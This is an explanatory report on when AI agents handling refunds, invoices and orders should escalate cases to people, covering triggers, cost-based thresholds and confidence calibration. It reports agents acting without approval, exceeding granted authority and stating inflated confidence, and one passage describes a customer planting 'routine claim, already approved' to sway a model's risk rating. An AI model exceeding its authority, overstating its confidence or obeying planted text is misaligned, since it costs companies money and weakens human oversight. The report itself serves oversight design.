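# Escalation thresholds and human handoff triggers for AI agents in supply chain, finance and customer service

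## How an AI agent's case reaches a person

An AI agent is software built on an AI model that takes actions in business systems, such as issuing a refund or placing an order. Companies use agents to answer customers, match invoices against deliveries and reorder stock. Agents will make some mistakes, and there are some actions a company would rather not leave to software even when the software gets them right, so companies write rules for when an agent must stop and pass the case to a person. IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), Singapore's official guidance for companies that deploy agents, does not give a single definition of an agent. It lists the usual features, which are some independent planning, deciding and acting over several steps towards a goal that a user has set.

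A human clerk needs fewer escalation rules than an AI agent because the clerk usually knows when to ask a manager about an odd claim. In *Emerging Trend in GenAI*, a note for FINRA, which oversees US brokerage firms, Ruppert observes that agents lack this tacit knowledge. Someone therefore has to write it down for them. The risks Ruppert lists include agents acting without human approval and exceeding the authority the user meant to give them.

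### One short delivery

Suppose a café orders twelve boxes of paper cups at $60 a box and nine arrive. The owner complains to the supplier, which runs three agents that could each fix the shortage. The service agent can refund $180. The finance agent can issue a credit note, a document that takes $180 off what the café owes. The supply chain agent can order three replacement boxes. If all three act, the supplier compensates the café three times. The complaint is an exception, meaning a case that the normal automated process cannot complete or is not allowed to. Here, the routine matching of invoices to deliveries stops because the invoice lists twelve boxes and the customer reports receiving nine.

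The service agent reads the complaint, looks up the order and proposes the refund, along with a confidence score that is supposed to give the probability that the decision is right. How far the score can be trusted depends on calibration, which is how closely confidence scores match how often the decisions turn out right. If only 80 in 100 of the decisions scored at 93% turn out right, the agent is overconfident, and a rule that relies on the score will let through more mistakes than the company expected.

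Before any money moves, the system checks for triggers, which are conditions that cause an escalation. Many triggers have a numerical limit, called the escalation threshold, such as 90% confidence or $500. A $180 refund at 93% confidence passes both checks. AWS's *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions*, design guidance from Amazon's cloud business, calls for fixed rules for these checks and warns against relying on a language model that reads the untrusted text in the request. Otherwise, a customer could lower a complaint's risk rating by writing "routine claim, already approved" in it.

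After the checks, the refund goes ahead, the system blocks it, or the case goes to a person. The system blocks a refund that breaks a hard limit, which neither the agent nor a person doing the same job can override. For example, the finance system might refuse any credit note larger than its invoice. A soft limit only gives a warning, which whoever is acting can override. Going ahead is also a decision. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026) point out in *Act or Escalate?* that every action an agent takes contains an implicit choice not to ask.

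Now suppose the driver never scanned the delivery, so there is no record of how many boxes came off the van. A missing-data trigger fires and the system escalates the case. Escalation is the decision to pass the case to a person instead of acting. The handoff is the transfer of the case, its history and responsibility for it to that person. If the agent tells the café owner that a colleague will be in touch but puts the case in a queue that nobody reads, it has escalated the case without handing it off.

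In the meantime the agent waits. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) describes the mechanics: the system registers the case as pending, notifies whoever has the authority to decide, and resumes the agent's work only when an answer comes back. (Its authors use "escalate" more broadly, so that the answer may also come from another agent with more authority.)

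Designs differ slightly in what they show the reviewer. In *Think Before You Act* (2026), the message contains the intended action, the rule that fired and the agent's reasoning. In *A2H* (2026), a proposed protocol for messages from agents to people, it contains the reason, the context and the input needed from the person. Specifying the input is sensible, since "please review" leaves the reviewer to work out what the question is. AWS adds the data sources and the likely consequences. IMDA wants the request kept short, with a risk rating or confidence score and no raw logs. It also cautions that an agent's written reasoning may not accurately explain why it acted. For the café, the most useful line on the screen is probably "no delivery scan found", which matters more than the agent's argument for the refund.

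The person then approves the refund, rejects it or changes it, perhaps to replacement boxes. If nobody answers in time, AWS recommends passing the case to a second reviewer or a manager, or falling back on a safe default, typically blocking the action. IMDA also recommends denial by default when no approver can be reached. Blocking the refund protects the supplier's money but leaves the café three boxes short. The last step is to record who decided, what the operation was, and when the request was sent and answered.

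### Kinds of trigger

Most triggers belong to one of six kinds, and the same delivery can illustrate all of them.

- Low confidence: the agent scores the refund at 72%, and the threshold is 90%.
- Amount: a restaurant chain reports thirty missing boxes, worth $1,800, and the agent may refund no more than $500.
- Forbidden action type: the customer wants the refund sent to a new bank account, and no agent may change account details, however small the sum.
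- Missing data: there is no delivery scan.
- Customer request or distress: the owner asks for a human being, or is plainly furious by the third message.
- Unusual pattern: this is the café's fourth short delivery in a month, when most customers have one a year.

*A2H* also includes a trigger that doesn't fit neatly with the others, which applies when an agent is stuck in a loop or has used up its permitted number of steps.

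These triggers rely on different sources of information. Ordinary code can check an amount, an action type or an empty field without input from the agent. A confidence score often comes from the same model whose decision is in doubt. Detecting distress usually requires a separate monitor. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (2026) examines customer service at the Chinese retailer Alibaba, where an algorithm checks the chat for frustration or scepticism and escalates when it detects either. An explicit request for a person is easier to detect, and customers care about being able to make one. In a February and March survey of 3,566 customers by the research and advisory firm Gartner (2026), 87% called it essential that companies using generative AI for service offer a way to reach a human.

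Companies generally join triggers with "or", so any one of them is enough to escalate a case. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives a rule under which an agent escalates if the estimated probability of success is below the confidence threshold, the action is irreversible, or its cost is over the agent's spending limit. Under this rule, a refund over the limit is escalated even if the agent is 99% confident. Each trigger a company adds can increase the number of escalations but never reduce it, so a company that adds one after every mistake will end up with a long queue.

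### Four outcomes

Whether the agent acts or escalates, and whether its proposed action was right, together give four outcomes.

| | The refund was right | The refund was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The agent acts | The café has its $180 within seconds | The finance agent had already issued a credit note, and the supplier pays twice |
| The system escalates | A person spends ten minutes confirming what the agent had proposed | A person spots the credit note and stops the second payment |

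The double payment is a missed escalation, a case the agent kept but should have sent to a person. The wasted ten minutes are a needless escalation, a case the agent sent to a person but would have gotten right. Error cost is the expected loss when the agent acts and is wrong. Review cost is the cost of having a person handle one escalated case, including the delay. The ratio between these costs determines where the threshold should be. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju note that an agent that fails to escalate when it is unsure spreads errors at scale, while one that always escalates saves no one any work.

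Reducing one error tends to increase the other because the scores of right and wrong decisions overlap. Some bad refunds get a confidence of 95%, and plenty of good ones get 92%. If the threshold rises from 90% to 97%, the system escalates the bad refunds at 95%, along with every good refund between 90% and 97%. *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (2018) applies a version of signal detection theory, the standard account of such decisions, to people working with automated sensors. The theory distinguishes sensitivity, which is how well a detector can tell the two sorts of case apart, from the cutoff, which is the point at which it raises the alarm. Moving the cutoff reduces one error but increases the other, so reducing both requires a detector that can better tell the cases apart.

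*Auditing Escalation Reliability in Healthcare LLM Agents* (2026) measures this tradeoff in agents built on five different models and run under a controller, a separate piece of routing software. With the controller, missed escalations fell to between 12% and 24% of the cases that needed a person, but the share of other cases that the agents correctly kept also dropped, to between 83% and 93%. At those rates, among 1,000 complaints of which 100 need a person, the agents would miss 12 to 24 and escalate 63 to 153 needlessly. The needless escalations could outnumber the justified ones because far more cases don't need a person. The count of needless escalations somewhat overstates the problem, since each model had 16 to 38 of them in the test, and for 6 to 10 of those the benchmark's own answer key accepted escalation as a reasonable response.

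Better detection can ease the trade-off between false alarms and misses. In *Reliable Self-Harm Risk Screening via Adaptive Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026), the system queried its models more often on difficult inputs and escalated when it couldn't reach a confident decision within its budget. On one dataset, this cut false alarms by 40% compared with a single agent, but misses stayed at 28% to 29% regardless of the number of queries. The system missed the same inputs each time, which the authors attribute to the quality of the human labels. Both tests come from healthcare, so the percentages won't carry over to refunds, but the overlap in scores that produces these errors exists in any business where the agent's scores are imperfect.

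### Approval before, review after

A company can also let the refund go out and have someone review it later. This delays nobody, whereas requiring approval first makes every customer in the queue wait but stops a mistake before any money is lost. A later reviewer can still find the mistake, recover the money if the action is reversible, and keep the agent from repeating the error.

IMDA describes four levels of human involvement. At the first, a person approves every action. At the second, the agent needs human input at significant steps, such as before any payment, and the person can take over at any time. At the third, it needs input only at critical steps, such as a payment above a set amount, or when something fails. At the fourth, it acts without human input, and staff may audit its actions afterwards. One agent can work at different levels for different tasks. For example, it can look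 up orders freely, issue refunds under $50 with a weekly sample check, and need approval for refunds above $500.

AWS warns that requiring a person to approve every action leads to rubber-stamping. One alternative is a standing approval, where a reviewer approves a pattern once and matching actions then go through. The pattern has to be narrow, such as "refunds of up to $200 for missing boxes, to the original card", because the reviewer doesn't judge each action separately. Approving a pattern as broad as "all refunds" would leave no human judgement in refund decisions.

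Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) offers some evidence of how people choose between approving an agent's actions and watching it work. New users of Claude Code, the company's programming agent, let it run without approvals in roughly 20% of sessions, and experienced users did so in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They had largely switched from approving to watching. This may not transfer well to customer service, because a programmer is present while the agent works, whereas nobody watches thousands of refund chats as they happen.

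Later review is also meant to find mistakes that no trigger was built to catch. If the price table is wrong and every refund is $6 too high, each refund is small and looks ordinary, and the agent issues it with high confidence. This is a silent failure, meaning one that continues while no trigger fires and all indicators look normal. The damage grows with the time to detection, which is how long the failure runs before a person learns of it.

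### How widely companies use agents

The official US figures cover AI of any kind, so at best they give an upper limit on how many firms use agents. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) reports from a Census Bureau survey that 18% of firms used AI in a business function between November 2025 and January 2026, or 32% when weighted by employment. Distribution, production and sourcing, which make up much of supply chain work, were among the functions where AI was least common.

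The best breakdown for agents specifically comes from the consultancy McKinsey, whose *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,719 people in May and June. At companies with more than $1 billion in revenue, 40% said they were scaling agents in at least one function, up from 27% a year earlier; at smaller companies the figure stayed at 22%. *Agent Use Follows Industry Value, Not Hype*, a digest of the same survey by the trade publication IDM, gives far lower figures for single functions, with 9% for service operations, 5% for supply chain or inventory management, and 5% for strategy and corporate finance, a category that covers more than invoice processing.

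Banks and other financial firms are further along. The *2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (Garvey, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a University of Cambridge survey whose partners include the Bank for International Settlements and the IMF, found that 52% of firms were adopting agents, including 29% of all firms that were still at the pilot stage. AI customer support had reached at least the pilot stage at 74% of firms, though not all of it used agents. The survey covers firms that sell financial services, so it provides little evidence about the accounts department of a company such as a paper cup supplier.

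Usage logs are consistent with the lower numbers. Anthropic classified about a million tool calls (single uses of an outside system by an agent) from late 2025 and early 2026. Nearly half were for software engineering, while customer service, finance and e-commerce each made up a few percent at most. A person appeared to be involved in some way in 73% of the calls, and only 0.8% looked irreversible. Both figures combine all kinds of work, and the data come from one provider, which used its own model to classify the calls. Anthropic's example of an irreversible action is sending an email to a customer, which is routine for a customer service agent.

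## Setting a threshold from the costs of error and review

The café's supplier escalates any refund that the agent scores below 90%. A company can calculate this threshold from the cost of an error and the cost of a review.

### The basic rule

Let p be the probability that the agent's decision is right. If the agent acts, it is wrong with probability 1 − p, so acting costs (1 − p) × error cost on average. Escalating costs the review cost whether or not the agent was right, since the reviewer spends the ten minutes either way. Escalation is cheaper when the review cost is less than (1 − p) × error cost, which rearranges to:

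escalate when p < 1 − (review cost ÷ error cost)

Suppose a review costs $6, and a wrong $180 refund costs the supplier $60 because it recovers two thirds of the money. (All figures for the café and its supplier are invented for illustration.) The threshold is 1 − 6/60, or 0.90. A refund with a 0.93 probability of being correct carries an expected loss of $4.20, so a $6 review would cost more than it saves. At 0.85 the expected loss is $9, and the review is worth paying for. If an error costs four times as much as a review, the threshold is 0.75, and if it costs fifty times as much, 0.98. If an error costs less than a review, the agent should never escalate.

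The rule is much older than AI agents. In *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, Chow (1970) described the best rule for when a pattern recognition system should reject an input instead of classifying it. *Optimal Strategies for Reject Option Classifiers* credits Chow with the cost model behind the rule, which assigns one cost to a wrong answer and another to giving no answer. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) gives the modern form, in which an error has a cost of 1 and the system rejects an input when the probability of the likeliest answer is no higher than 1 minus the cost of rejecting. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) gives a broader principle, which is to assign a cost to each prediction under each possible truth and choose the prediction with the lowest expected cost. An agent can apply this principle by including escalation among the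 options it compares.

For AI agents, DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju prove that this threshold is the only one that minimises expected cost, provided the confidence scores are perfectly calibrated and an error costs more than a review. Their argument is easiest to follow by moving the threshold up slightly. The only cases affected are those with p right at the threshold, which the agent used to keep and now escalates. Each of them used to cost (1 − p) × error cost and now costs one review. Below 0.90 in the café's example that swap saves money, and above 0.90 it loses money, so the total cost falls until the threshold reaches 0.90 and then rises. (If no cases score anywhere near 0.90, the neighbouring thresholds all cost the same.)

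The second theorem deals with scores that are off by a constant amount. If an agent's scores run five points too high, a threshold of 0.90 works like one of 0.85. The agent will handle a refund whose true p is 0.86 without review, accepting an expected loss of $8.40 to avoid a $6 review. The expected cost rises with the size of the bias in either direction. Models also apply the rule inconsistently when a prompt describes the costs, so it is safer to have ordinary code make the comparison.

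### Reviewers who make mistakes

The basic rule assumes that the reviewer is always right. Let q be the probability that the reviewer decides correctly. Escalating now costs the review cost plus (1 − q) × error cost, and the rule becomes:

escalate when p < q − (review cost ÷ error cost)

With q at 0.95, the café's threshold drops from 0.90 to 0.85. For a refund at 0.87, acting has an expected cost of $7.80. Review has an expected cost of $9, which is the $6 fee plus $3 of expected loss because the reviewer is wrong one time in twenty. The agent should therefore keep the case.

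This version still assumes that the reviewer is equally accurate on every case. That's doubtful, because reviewers get the cases that were hard for the agent, and these may be hard for people too. A company should therefore measure q on escalated cases rather than on all of the reviewer's work.

Yu, Liu and Zhang (2026), in *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift*, tested the effect of reviewer error using a model that predicted from weather and river flow whether the Columbia River would be warmer than 18°C, which can harm salmon. They set the cost of a missed warm day at 100 times the cost of a review, and the cost of a false alarm at three times. The model alone was right on 92.7% of all days. It was right on 93.05% of the escalated days, so review would improve accuracy only if reviewers were right more often than that. Simulated reviewers who were right 90% of the time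 lowered overall accuracy to 91.3%, while those who were right 95% of the time raised it to 93.6%.

The threshold was so high because a missed warm day had such a high cost that even a slight risk of one justified a review. As a result, most of the escalated predictions were already right. When the simulated reviewers were right only 70% of the time, including their accuracy in the rule cut the daily cost from the equivalent of 1.99 reviews to 1.56, but accuracy was still poor, at 84.2%.

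The two kinds of mistake also need different thresholds. With perfect reviewers and these costs, the system should escalate a "safe" prediction if the risk of error is above 1%, but a "warm" prediction only if the risk is above 33%. For refunds, if wrongly refusing one costs $300 in lost orders, wrongly paying one costs $60 and a review costs $6, the system should escalate refusals when its confidence is below 98% and payments when it is below 90%.

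Having the agent lean towards the less costly mistake may cost less than review. Yu and colleagues' system, which combined six kinds of warning signal, cost the equivalent of 0.567 reviews a day, 78% less than leaving the model's predictions alone. A fully automatic rule that accounted for the unequal costs of mistakes cost nearly as little, at 0.596, with no reviewer. Chow's simple confidence rule cost less than both, at 0.416.

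### From a probability to a money limit

Staff usually find a limit in dollars easier to work with than one in probabilities. If the whole amount is at risk when the agent is wrong, the error cost is the amount itself, and the basic rule becomes:

escalate when the amount > review cost ÷ (1 − p)

The table uses an illustrative review cost of $8 throughout. With p at 0.98, the limit is $400, because a 2% chance of losing $400 is an expected loss of $8. If the company can recover part of a wrong payment, only the rest counts as a loss, so the limit rises.

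| Probability that the agent is right | Nothing recoverable | Half recoverable | Three quarters recoverable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | $160 | $320 | $640 |
| 98% | $400 | $800 | $1,600 |
| 99% | $800 | $1,600 | $3,200 |

Raising p from 98% to 99% doubles the limit, and a company would have to check many hundreds of decisions to tell those two values apart. Mistakes can also cost more than the money sent. If each wrong payment costs another $100 in staff time and lost goodwill, the $400 limit falls to $300.

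Banks can set a threshold for fraud in the same way. *Instance-Dependent Cost-Sensitive Learning for Detecting Transfer Fraud* (Höppner, Baesens and colleagues, 2020) uses Elkan's principle to derive the rule that a bank should treat a transfer as fraudulent when the probability of fraud is higher than the investigation cost divided by the amount. For example, suppose a €1,000 transfer has a 10% chance of being fraudulent and costs €10 to investigate. Letting it through has an expected loss of €100, so the bank should stop it even though it is 90% likely to be legitimate. Höppner and colleagues note that a bank could also count the customer's annoyance as a cost, which would raise the threshold for stopping a payment.

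Reviewer error raises the limit above which a payment should be escalated. The limit becomes review cost ÷ (q − p), where q is the reviewer's accuracy and p is the agent's. If the agent is right 98% of the time, a reviewer who is right 99% of the time raises the limit from $400 to $800. If the reviewer is also right only 98% of the time, the formula never supports escalation, which would be a strange policy for a million-dollar payment. The formula treats the reviewer as making a new decision that replaces the agent's, but a person who checks the agent's work may catch mistakes they wouldn't have made themselves.

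It is better to ask how much loss the review would prevent. Xu, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable*, say to intervene when the expected loss avoided is at least as large as the extra cost of intervening. They also point out that the same action can be harmless for one customer and catastrophic for another, so a single limit will fit some customers badly. *Risk Is Not Review Value* (2026) adds that review priority should depend partly on whether the reviewer can do anything about the error. A reviewer may know no more than the agent did if, for example, nobody scanned the café's delivery and the driver doesn't remember it.

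### Tasks with many steps

Handling a claim can take an agent dozens of steps, and it could escalate at any of them. Shaikh (2026), in *Knowing When to Ask for Help*, calls this Bayesian self-escalation, because the model updates its estimate of success as evidence comes in while it works. The model hands the task to a stronger model, not to a person. At step t of T, it escalates if its estimated chance of finishing correctly is below:

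q − γ/L + (T − t)κ/L

Here q is the probability that the stronger model gets the task right, γ is the cost of escalating, L is the cost of a wrong final answer and κ is the cost of each further step. The first two terms are the reviewer-error rule in different notation. The third is the cost of the remaining steps, which the weaker model avoids by escalating now. This term raises the threshold early in the task and is zero at the last step.

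The formula did badly in Shaikh's own simulation. The costs put the threshold at 0.83 for the first of 40 steps and 0.75 for the last, but the weaker model was expected to succeed on only 60% of tasks. As a result, the formula escalated 62% of tasks at the first step. It compares escalating now with never escalating, and leaves out the option of working a little longer before deciding. A policy that included this option kept the threshold below 0.1 until the last step. It escalated 40% of tasks, compared with 68% under the formula, and got 96.0% right instead of 93.4%, at a lower cost.

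No threshold helped much when the model was confidently wrong. Shaikh made 30% of the failing tasks look like successes, and accuracy fell from 95.2% to 85.7%. The escalation rate also fell, from 47% to 37%, when it should have risen.

Shaikh then tested the idea on two Qwen coding models and 257 programming tasks. The small model solved 62.3% of them and the large one 80.9%. Together they solved 74.7%, with the small model escalating 37% of tasks, on average 29% of the way through an attempt. The pair generated 2% fewer tokens (the units of text that models produce) than the small model alone, because the small model abandoned attempts that were going badly. When it finished every attempt before deciding whether to escalate, the pair reached about the same accuracy but generated 41% more tokens than the small model alone. These comparisons count both models' tokens equally, though the large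 model's tokens cost more. The test also used one fixed threshold instead of the formula.

The test also shows why q should be estimated from escalated cases. The large model solved 81% of all tasks but only 56% of those the small model had failed.

When the handoff is to a person, the third term hardly matters. If an error costs $60, twenty remaining steps at one cent each raise the threshold by about 0.003. What the steps do matters far more. In Shaikh's model a step uses only computing time, but a business agent might send a refund at step three and become uncertain at step five. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of the field, points out that deferring is most valuable before the agent commits to anything and may become less valuable as side effects accumulate. The natural place for the check is just before the first step the agent can't undo.

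### Savings in content moderation

*LLM Performance Predictors* (Bachar, Levi and colleagues, 2026) put dollar amounts on the costs of error and review in content moderation. A small second model estimated how likely the language model's answer was to be right, using signals such as the probabilities behind the answer and the model's stated confidence. If the estimate was below a threshold, the item went to a human reviewer. The review cost was the reviewer's time multiplied by their hourly rate. The error cost was the projected loss of business from customers leaving over uncaught mistakes. A review cost about 64% as much as an error.

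On text, the reported cost with GPT-4o-mini was $38, compared with $132 for the best simple confidence measure, and escalations fell from 331 to 148. The other six models tested on text had reported savings of roughly 30% to 45%. On video, GPT-4o-mini's cost fell by 41%, but three of the nine models showed no saving.

These dollar figures understate total spending because the cost measure charges for every error that gets through and also subtracts the value of every error a reviewer catches, which counts the benefit of a catch twice. Total spending can be roughly estimated from the published numbers by assuming that reviewers are always right. Letting all 150 errors in the text test through costs $127, or about $0.85 each, which implies that a review costs about $0.54. GPT-4o-mini's 148 reviews then cost about $80 and the 50 or so remaining errors about $42, for a total of around $123. That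 is much less than the roughly $219 for the simple measure, but only about $4 less than the cost without reviewers. For GPT-4.1-mini, the total is about $143, which is more than the cost without reviewers.

The basic rule explains why the gains are so small. When a review costs 64% as much as an error, escalation saves money only if more than 64% of the escalated cases are wrong. In the text test, about 67% of escalated cases were wrong for GPT-4o-mini and 55% for GPT-4.1-mini. A company whose errors cost fifty times as much as its reviews could save money with a much less accurate detector.

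### When the error cost is a guess

The obvious objection is that companies rarely know what an error costs. For their estimate, Bachar and colleagues had to project how many customers would leave. They also recalculated their results for other cost ratios, but for all seven models on text, the reported cost falls and then rises as reviews become more expensive, when it could only rise if the decisions were held fixed.

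When the exact cost ratio is unknown, Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025) recommend judging a system over all the plausible ratios in *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation*. Suppose a review costs $6 and an error costs between $30 and $120. The confidence threshold is then between 0.80 and 0.95. The agent should escalate below 0.80 and act above 0.95, so a better estimate of the error cost would change only the cases in between. If those are one case in fifty, the estimate isn't worth much effort. Flores and colleagues also warn that a single ratio can oversimplify. In prostate cancer screening, for example, a missed cancer can mean death and needless treatment can cause erectile dysfunction, and patients differ in how they weigh the two.

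The formula can also be used to work out the error cost that a threshold implies, which is the review cost divided by 1 minus the threshold. If a review costs $6, a 97% threshold makes sense only if an error costs about $200. A manager who can't estimate the cost of an error may still be able to tell whether $200 is far off.

A company can also fix the share of cases it escalates instead of setting the threshold from costs. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) describes methods that limit this share, including one that sets a separate limit for each of the two classes of case. This is practical when the number of reviewers is fixed, but staffing then determines the threshold, regardless of what errors cost. The cost of review can also vary, and *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) adds a cost for each case waiting in the queue.

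### Rare disasters and duties without a price

An average taken from past errors can also miss rare, large losses. Suppose 999 of every 1,000 wrong refunds cost $40 and the other one leads to a $50,000 fraud. The true average is about $90, but a company that has seen 1,000 errors has a 37% chance of never having seen the $50,000 loss. In that case, it would put the error cost at $40 and set the threshold at 0.85, when it should be about 0.93. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) warns that losses from AI agents in general could follow this pattern, with rare, severe events making up most of the expected loss, if little is done to control them.

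Insurers deal with such losses by adding a surcharge for the worst cases. The usual measure is conditional value-at-risk, the average loss among the worst outcomes, such as the worst 5%. *Risk-Sensitive Agent Compositions* (2025) applies this measure to agents. Xu and colleagues set an insurance premium by adding a multiple of it to the expected loss. They also tested intervention rules on 1,000 recorded runs of coding agents, and the rules cut the average loss in the worst 5% of cases by 72%. The loss amounts came from their own pricing rules, since no record of real insurance claims against AI agents exists yet. A company that has never had a disaster also has little data on its worst 5% of outcomes.

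A worst-case limit can be set without estimating probabilities. *Insuring Every Action* (2026) proposes setting aside a cautious reserve for each irreversible action, such as a refund or payment, and counting the reserves against a fixed budget. Suppose the supplier sets a budget of $5,000 a day and reserves the full amount of every refund. After 27 refunds of $180, the next one goes to a person, however confident the agent is. Even if a faulty price table makes every refund wrong, the agent's refunds can't cost the supplier more than $5,000 that day. The threshold formula doesn't limit total losses, because it treats each case separately.

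An error cost can't adequately represent some duties. If the law requires a person to decide a certain kind of case, an agent that decides it breaks the law even when its decision is correct. Any finite error cost gives a threshold below 1, so an agent that is confident enough will go ahead. If the error cost is infinite, the threshold under the reviewer-error rule equals q, and an agent that is more accurate than the reviewer still keeps the case. Such duties need a rule that no score can override, and the system should check it before calculating anything.

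Unfamiliar cases can justify a similar rule, since a score calibrated on past cases may be unreliable on new ones. Yu and colleagues had their system treat the risk of error as at least 50% whenever conditions were far from those in its training data, whatever the model's confidence. They then moved the model to ten other river stations, where it was wrong on 34% to 83% of days. Chow's confidence rule escalated only 8% to 36% of days at these stations. With the 50% minimum, the system sent every day to review, which had the lowest cost of any policy tested at eight of the ten stations, assuming perfect reviewers with unlimited time. Yu and colleagues regard this as a fallback and say that such a system needs calibrating on local data before long-term use.

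## Confidence scores and models' own decisions to escalate

The threshold formulas all start from p, the probability that the agent's decision is right. Nobody can observe p for a single refund, because the refund turns out either right or wrong. The system has to estimate p from the model's self-reports or its behavior.

### Where the score comes from

The easiest way to get a confidence score is to prompt the model for a number from 0 to 100 along with its answer. This works with any model, but the number is generated text, just like the answer. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) compares three such prompting methods, and all three produced scores above the agents' actual success rate. The paper suggests that the cause may be a structural bias, because an agent that has already committed to an action tends to justify it. It still describes the scores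 as useful for ranking cases from doubtful to safe.

Confidence scores can fail even to rank answers by how likely they are to be right. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) tested six frontier models on a narrow task about guessing authors' ages. For five of them, stated confidence either didn't predict whether an answer was right or tended to be higher when it was wrong. Average confidence differed reliably between models, so a score of 95 mostly indicated which model had answered. The paper cites training as a possible cause, since learning by imitating examples tends to give models calibrated confidence, while being rewarded for good answers tends to make them overconfident.

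Token probabilities are a second source of confidence scores. A language model generates text one token at a time and computes a probability for each candidate. If the prompt allows only "1" for paying a refund and "0" for refusing it, the probability of the chosen digit can serve as the score. In their content moderation study, Bachar and colleagues used four digits, for no, yes, not enough evidence and unclear policy. They calculated the top probability, the gap between the top two, and the entropy, which measures how widely the probability is spread across the digits. Asking the models to reason step by step before answering inflated their confidence and made calibration worse, probably because the reasoning has settled the answer by the time the model generates the digit.

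In 2026 several companies began selling such scores directly, through decision models. A decision model takes a question and a list of allowed answers, and returns a probability for each answer without writing any text. TypeSafe's JEV was an early example. OpenAI's *Build more responsive apps with the Decisions API* (2026) announced the general release of a similar service in October, built on GPT-6 Luna and up to ten times faster than using Luna the normal way.

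The system can also run the same case several times, with some randomness, and count how often the answers agree. If eight runs out of ten propose the refund, the score is 80%. Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, used ten runs per question for scores of this kind. Ten runs cost about ten times as much as one, and if the model misreads the delivery record the same way every time, the score will be 100% despite the error. The runs must also only propose the refund, because if each run issued it, the café would be refunded repeatedly.

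The last option is a second model trained to predict the first one's errors. In the moderation study, Bachar and colleagues used a ridge regression, essentially a weighted sum of the signals, including the two "inconclusive" answers. They trained it on about 3,500 text decisions already marked right or wrong. Such scores are usually measured by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right decision scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. On text, the second model raised GPT-4o-mini's AUROC from 0.84, with the best single signal, to 0.93. On videos, with only about 800 training cases, it raised the AUROC from 0.84 to 0.89 for GPT-4o-mini but lowered it from 0.75 to 0.68 for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. Token probabilities generally contributed most. Leaving out stated confidence raised costs by 5% to 15%, so it helps even though it is a poor score by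 itself.

### Checking calibration

To check calibration, a company groups past cases with known answers by confidence score, then compares each group's average score with the share of cases the model got right.

Suppose the café's supplier pulls 1,000 past refunds that the agent scored at 95%, and staff find that 880 were right. The score implied 50 errors, but there were 120. The agent issued all of these refunds because the score was above the 90% threshold. At $60 per error, the expected loss on each refund was $7.20 instead of the implied $3, so an accurate $6 review would have been worth paying for. The threshold was right for the costs and the code applied it correctly, but the score was seven points too high. Treating a score of 95% as 88% fixes this by sending the whole group to review.

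If staff check 100 refunds and 88 are right, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 80% to 93%. That's enough to show that 95% is too high, but not whether the true rate is above or below 90%. If it is 88%, staff would need to check about 1,000 cases to show that it's below 90%.

*Jev calibration, tested on 1,232 banking support messages* (Islam, 2026), a test run for the consultancy Verne, compares JEV's confidence scores with its accuracy. JEV sorted each message into one of 77 categories. Its average score was 88.1%, but it was right 79.5% of the time, and the gap varied widely by score. JEV gave 41% of its answers a score of 1.0, and 97.5% of those were right. Of the answers scored between 0.6 and 0.7, only 44% were right. A company that relied on the average gap would subtract about nine points from every score, which would lower the highest scores too much and those between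 0.6 and 0.7 far too little.

Temperature scaling is a common way to correct confidence scores. It uses a single number, fitted on labelled cases, to make all the probabilities more or less extreme without changing the model's answers. Islam measured the average gap between score and accuracy across the groups, weighted by group size. Fitting the temperature on 50 labelled messages cut the typical gap on other messages from 9.2 points to 5.9, and using 400 barely improved on that. Rescaling cannot fix the scores for the 6.2% of messages where JEV gave the correct category a probability of exactly zero.

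A correction has to be checked again on each new task. Islam cites an audit of police crash reports in which JEV was underconfident, although it was overconfident on bank messages. In *JEV-as-a-Judge*, Li, Miao and colleagues (2026) used small samples to fit separate temperatures for three kinds of judgment. One fit made the probabilities more extreme, and the other two made them less extreme. On new cases, the corrections improved the probabilities for one task and made them slightly worse for the other two.

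The same confidence score can also correspond to different levels of accuracy within one call centre. *Can Decision Models Replace LLMs in Real-World Contact Center Classification and Judging* (Laskar, Fu and Bhushan TN, 2026) tested nine decision models on data from the phone company Dialpad. When JEV sorted customers' requests by intent, it was right on 97.1% of the answers it scored at 0.9 or more, compared with 78.7% overall. When OpenAI's decision model labelled call outcomes, it gave 44% of calls a score of 0.9 or more and was right on only 75% of those.

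Their most worrying result for escalation is that eight of the nine models recognised only 6% to 27% of requests that fit none of the listed intents, while Google's Gemini-Decision-1 recognised 87%. The requests in this test were synthetic. Of the 14 intent errors that JEV made with a score of 0.9 or more, 12 were on requests of this kind. A confidence threshold of 0.9 would have let those 12 through, although a request that fits no category is a very good candidate for a human. A company should therefore include such requests in its calibration sample, even if it has to write them itself.

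General-purpose models vary just as much. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (Sánchez, 2026) tested six models on 41 questions about synthetic finance and insurance documents, asking each question three times. When GPT-5.6 Sol had only the relevant documents, it stated a confidence of at least 90 for all 123 answers, so a 90% threshold would have escalated none of them. Its stated confidence averaged 98.5, but 83% of the answers were right. Claude Fable 5 was close to calibrated on its most confident answers, with an average stated confidence of 94.5 and 95% right. With irrelevant documents mixed in, its average confidence on such answers was 93.5, and 89% were right. The gaps may be somewhat overstated because the automatic grader marked some correct answers wrong for their format, such as "$8.4M" instead of "$8.4 million".

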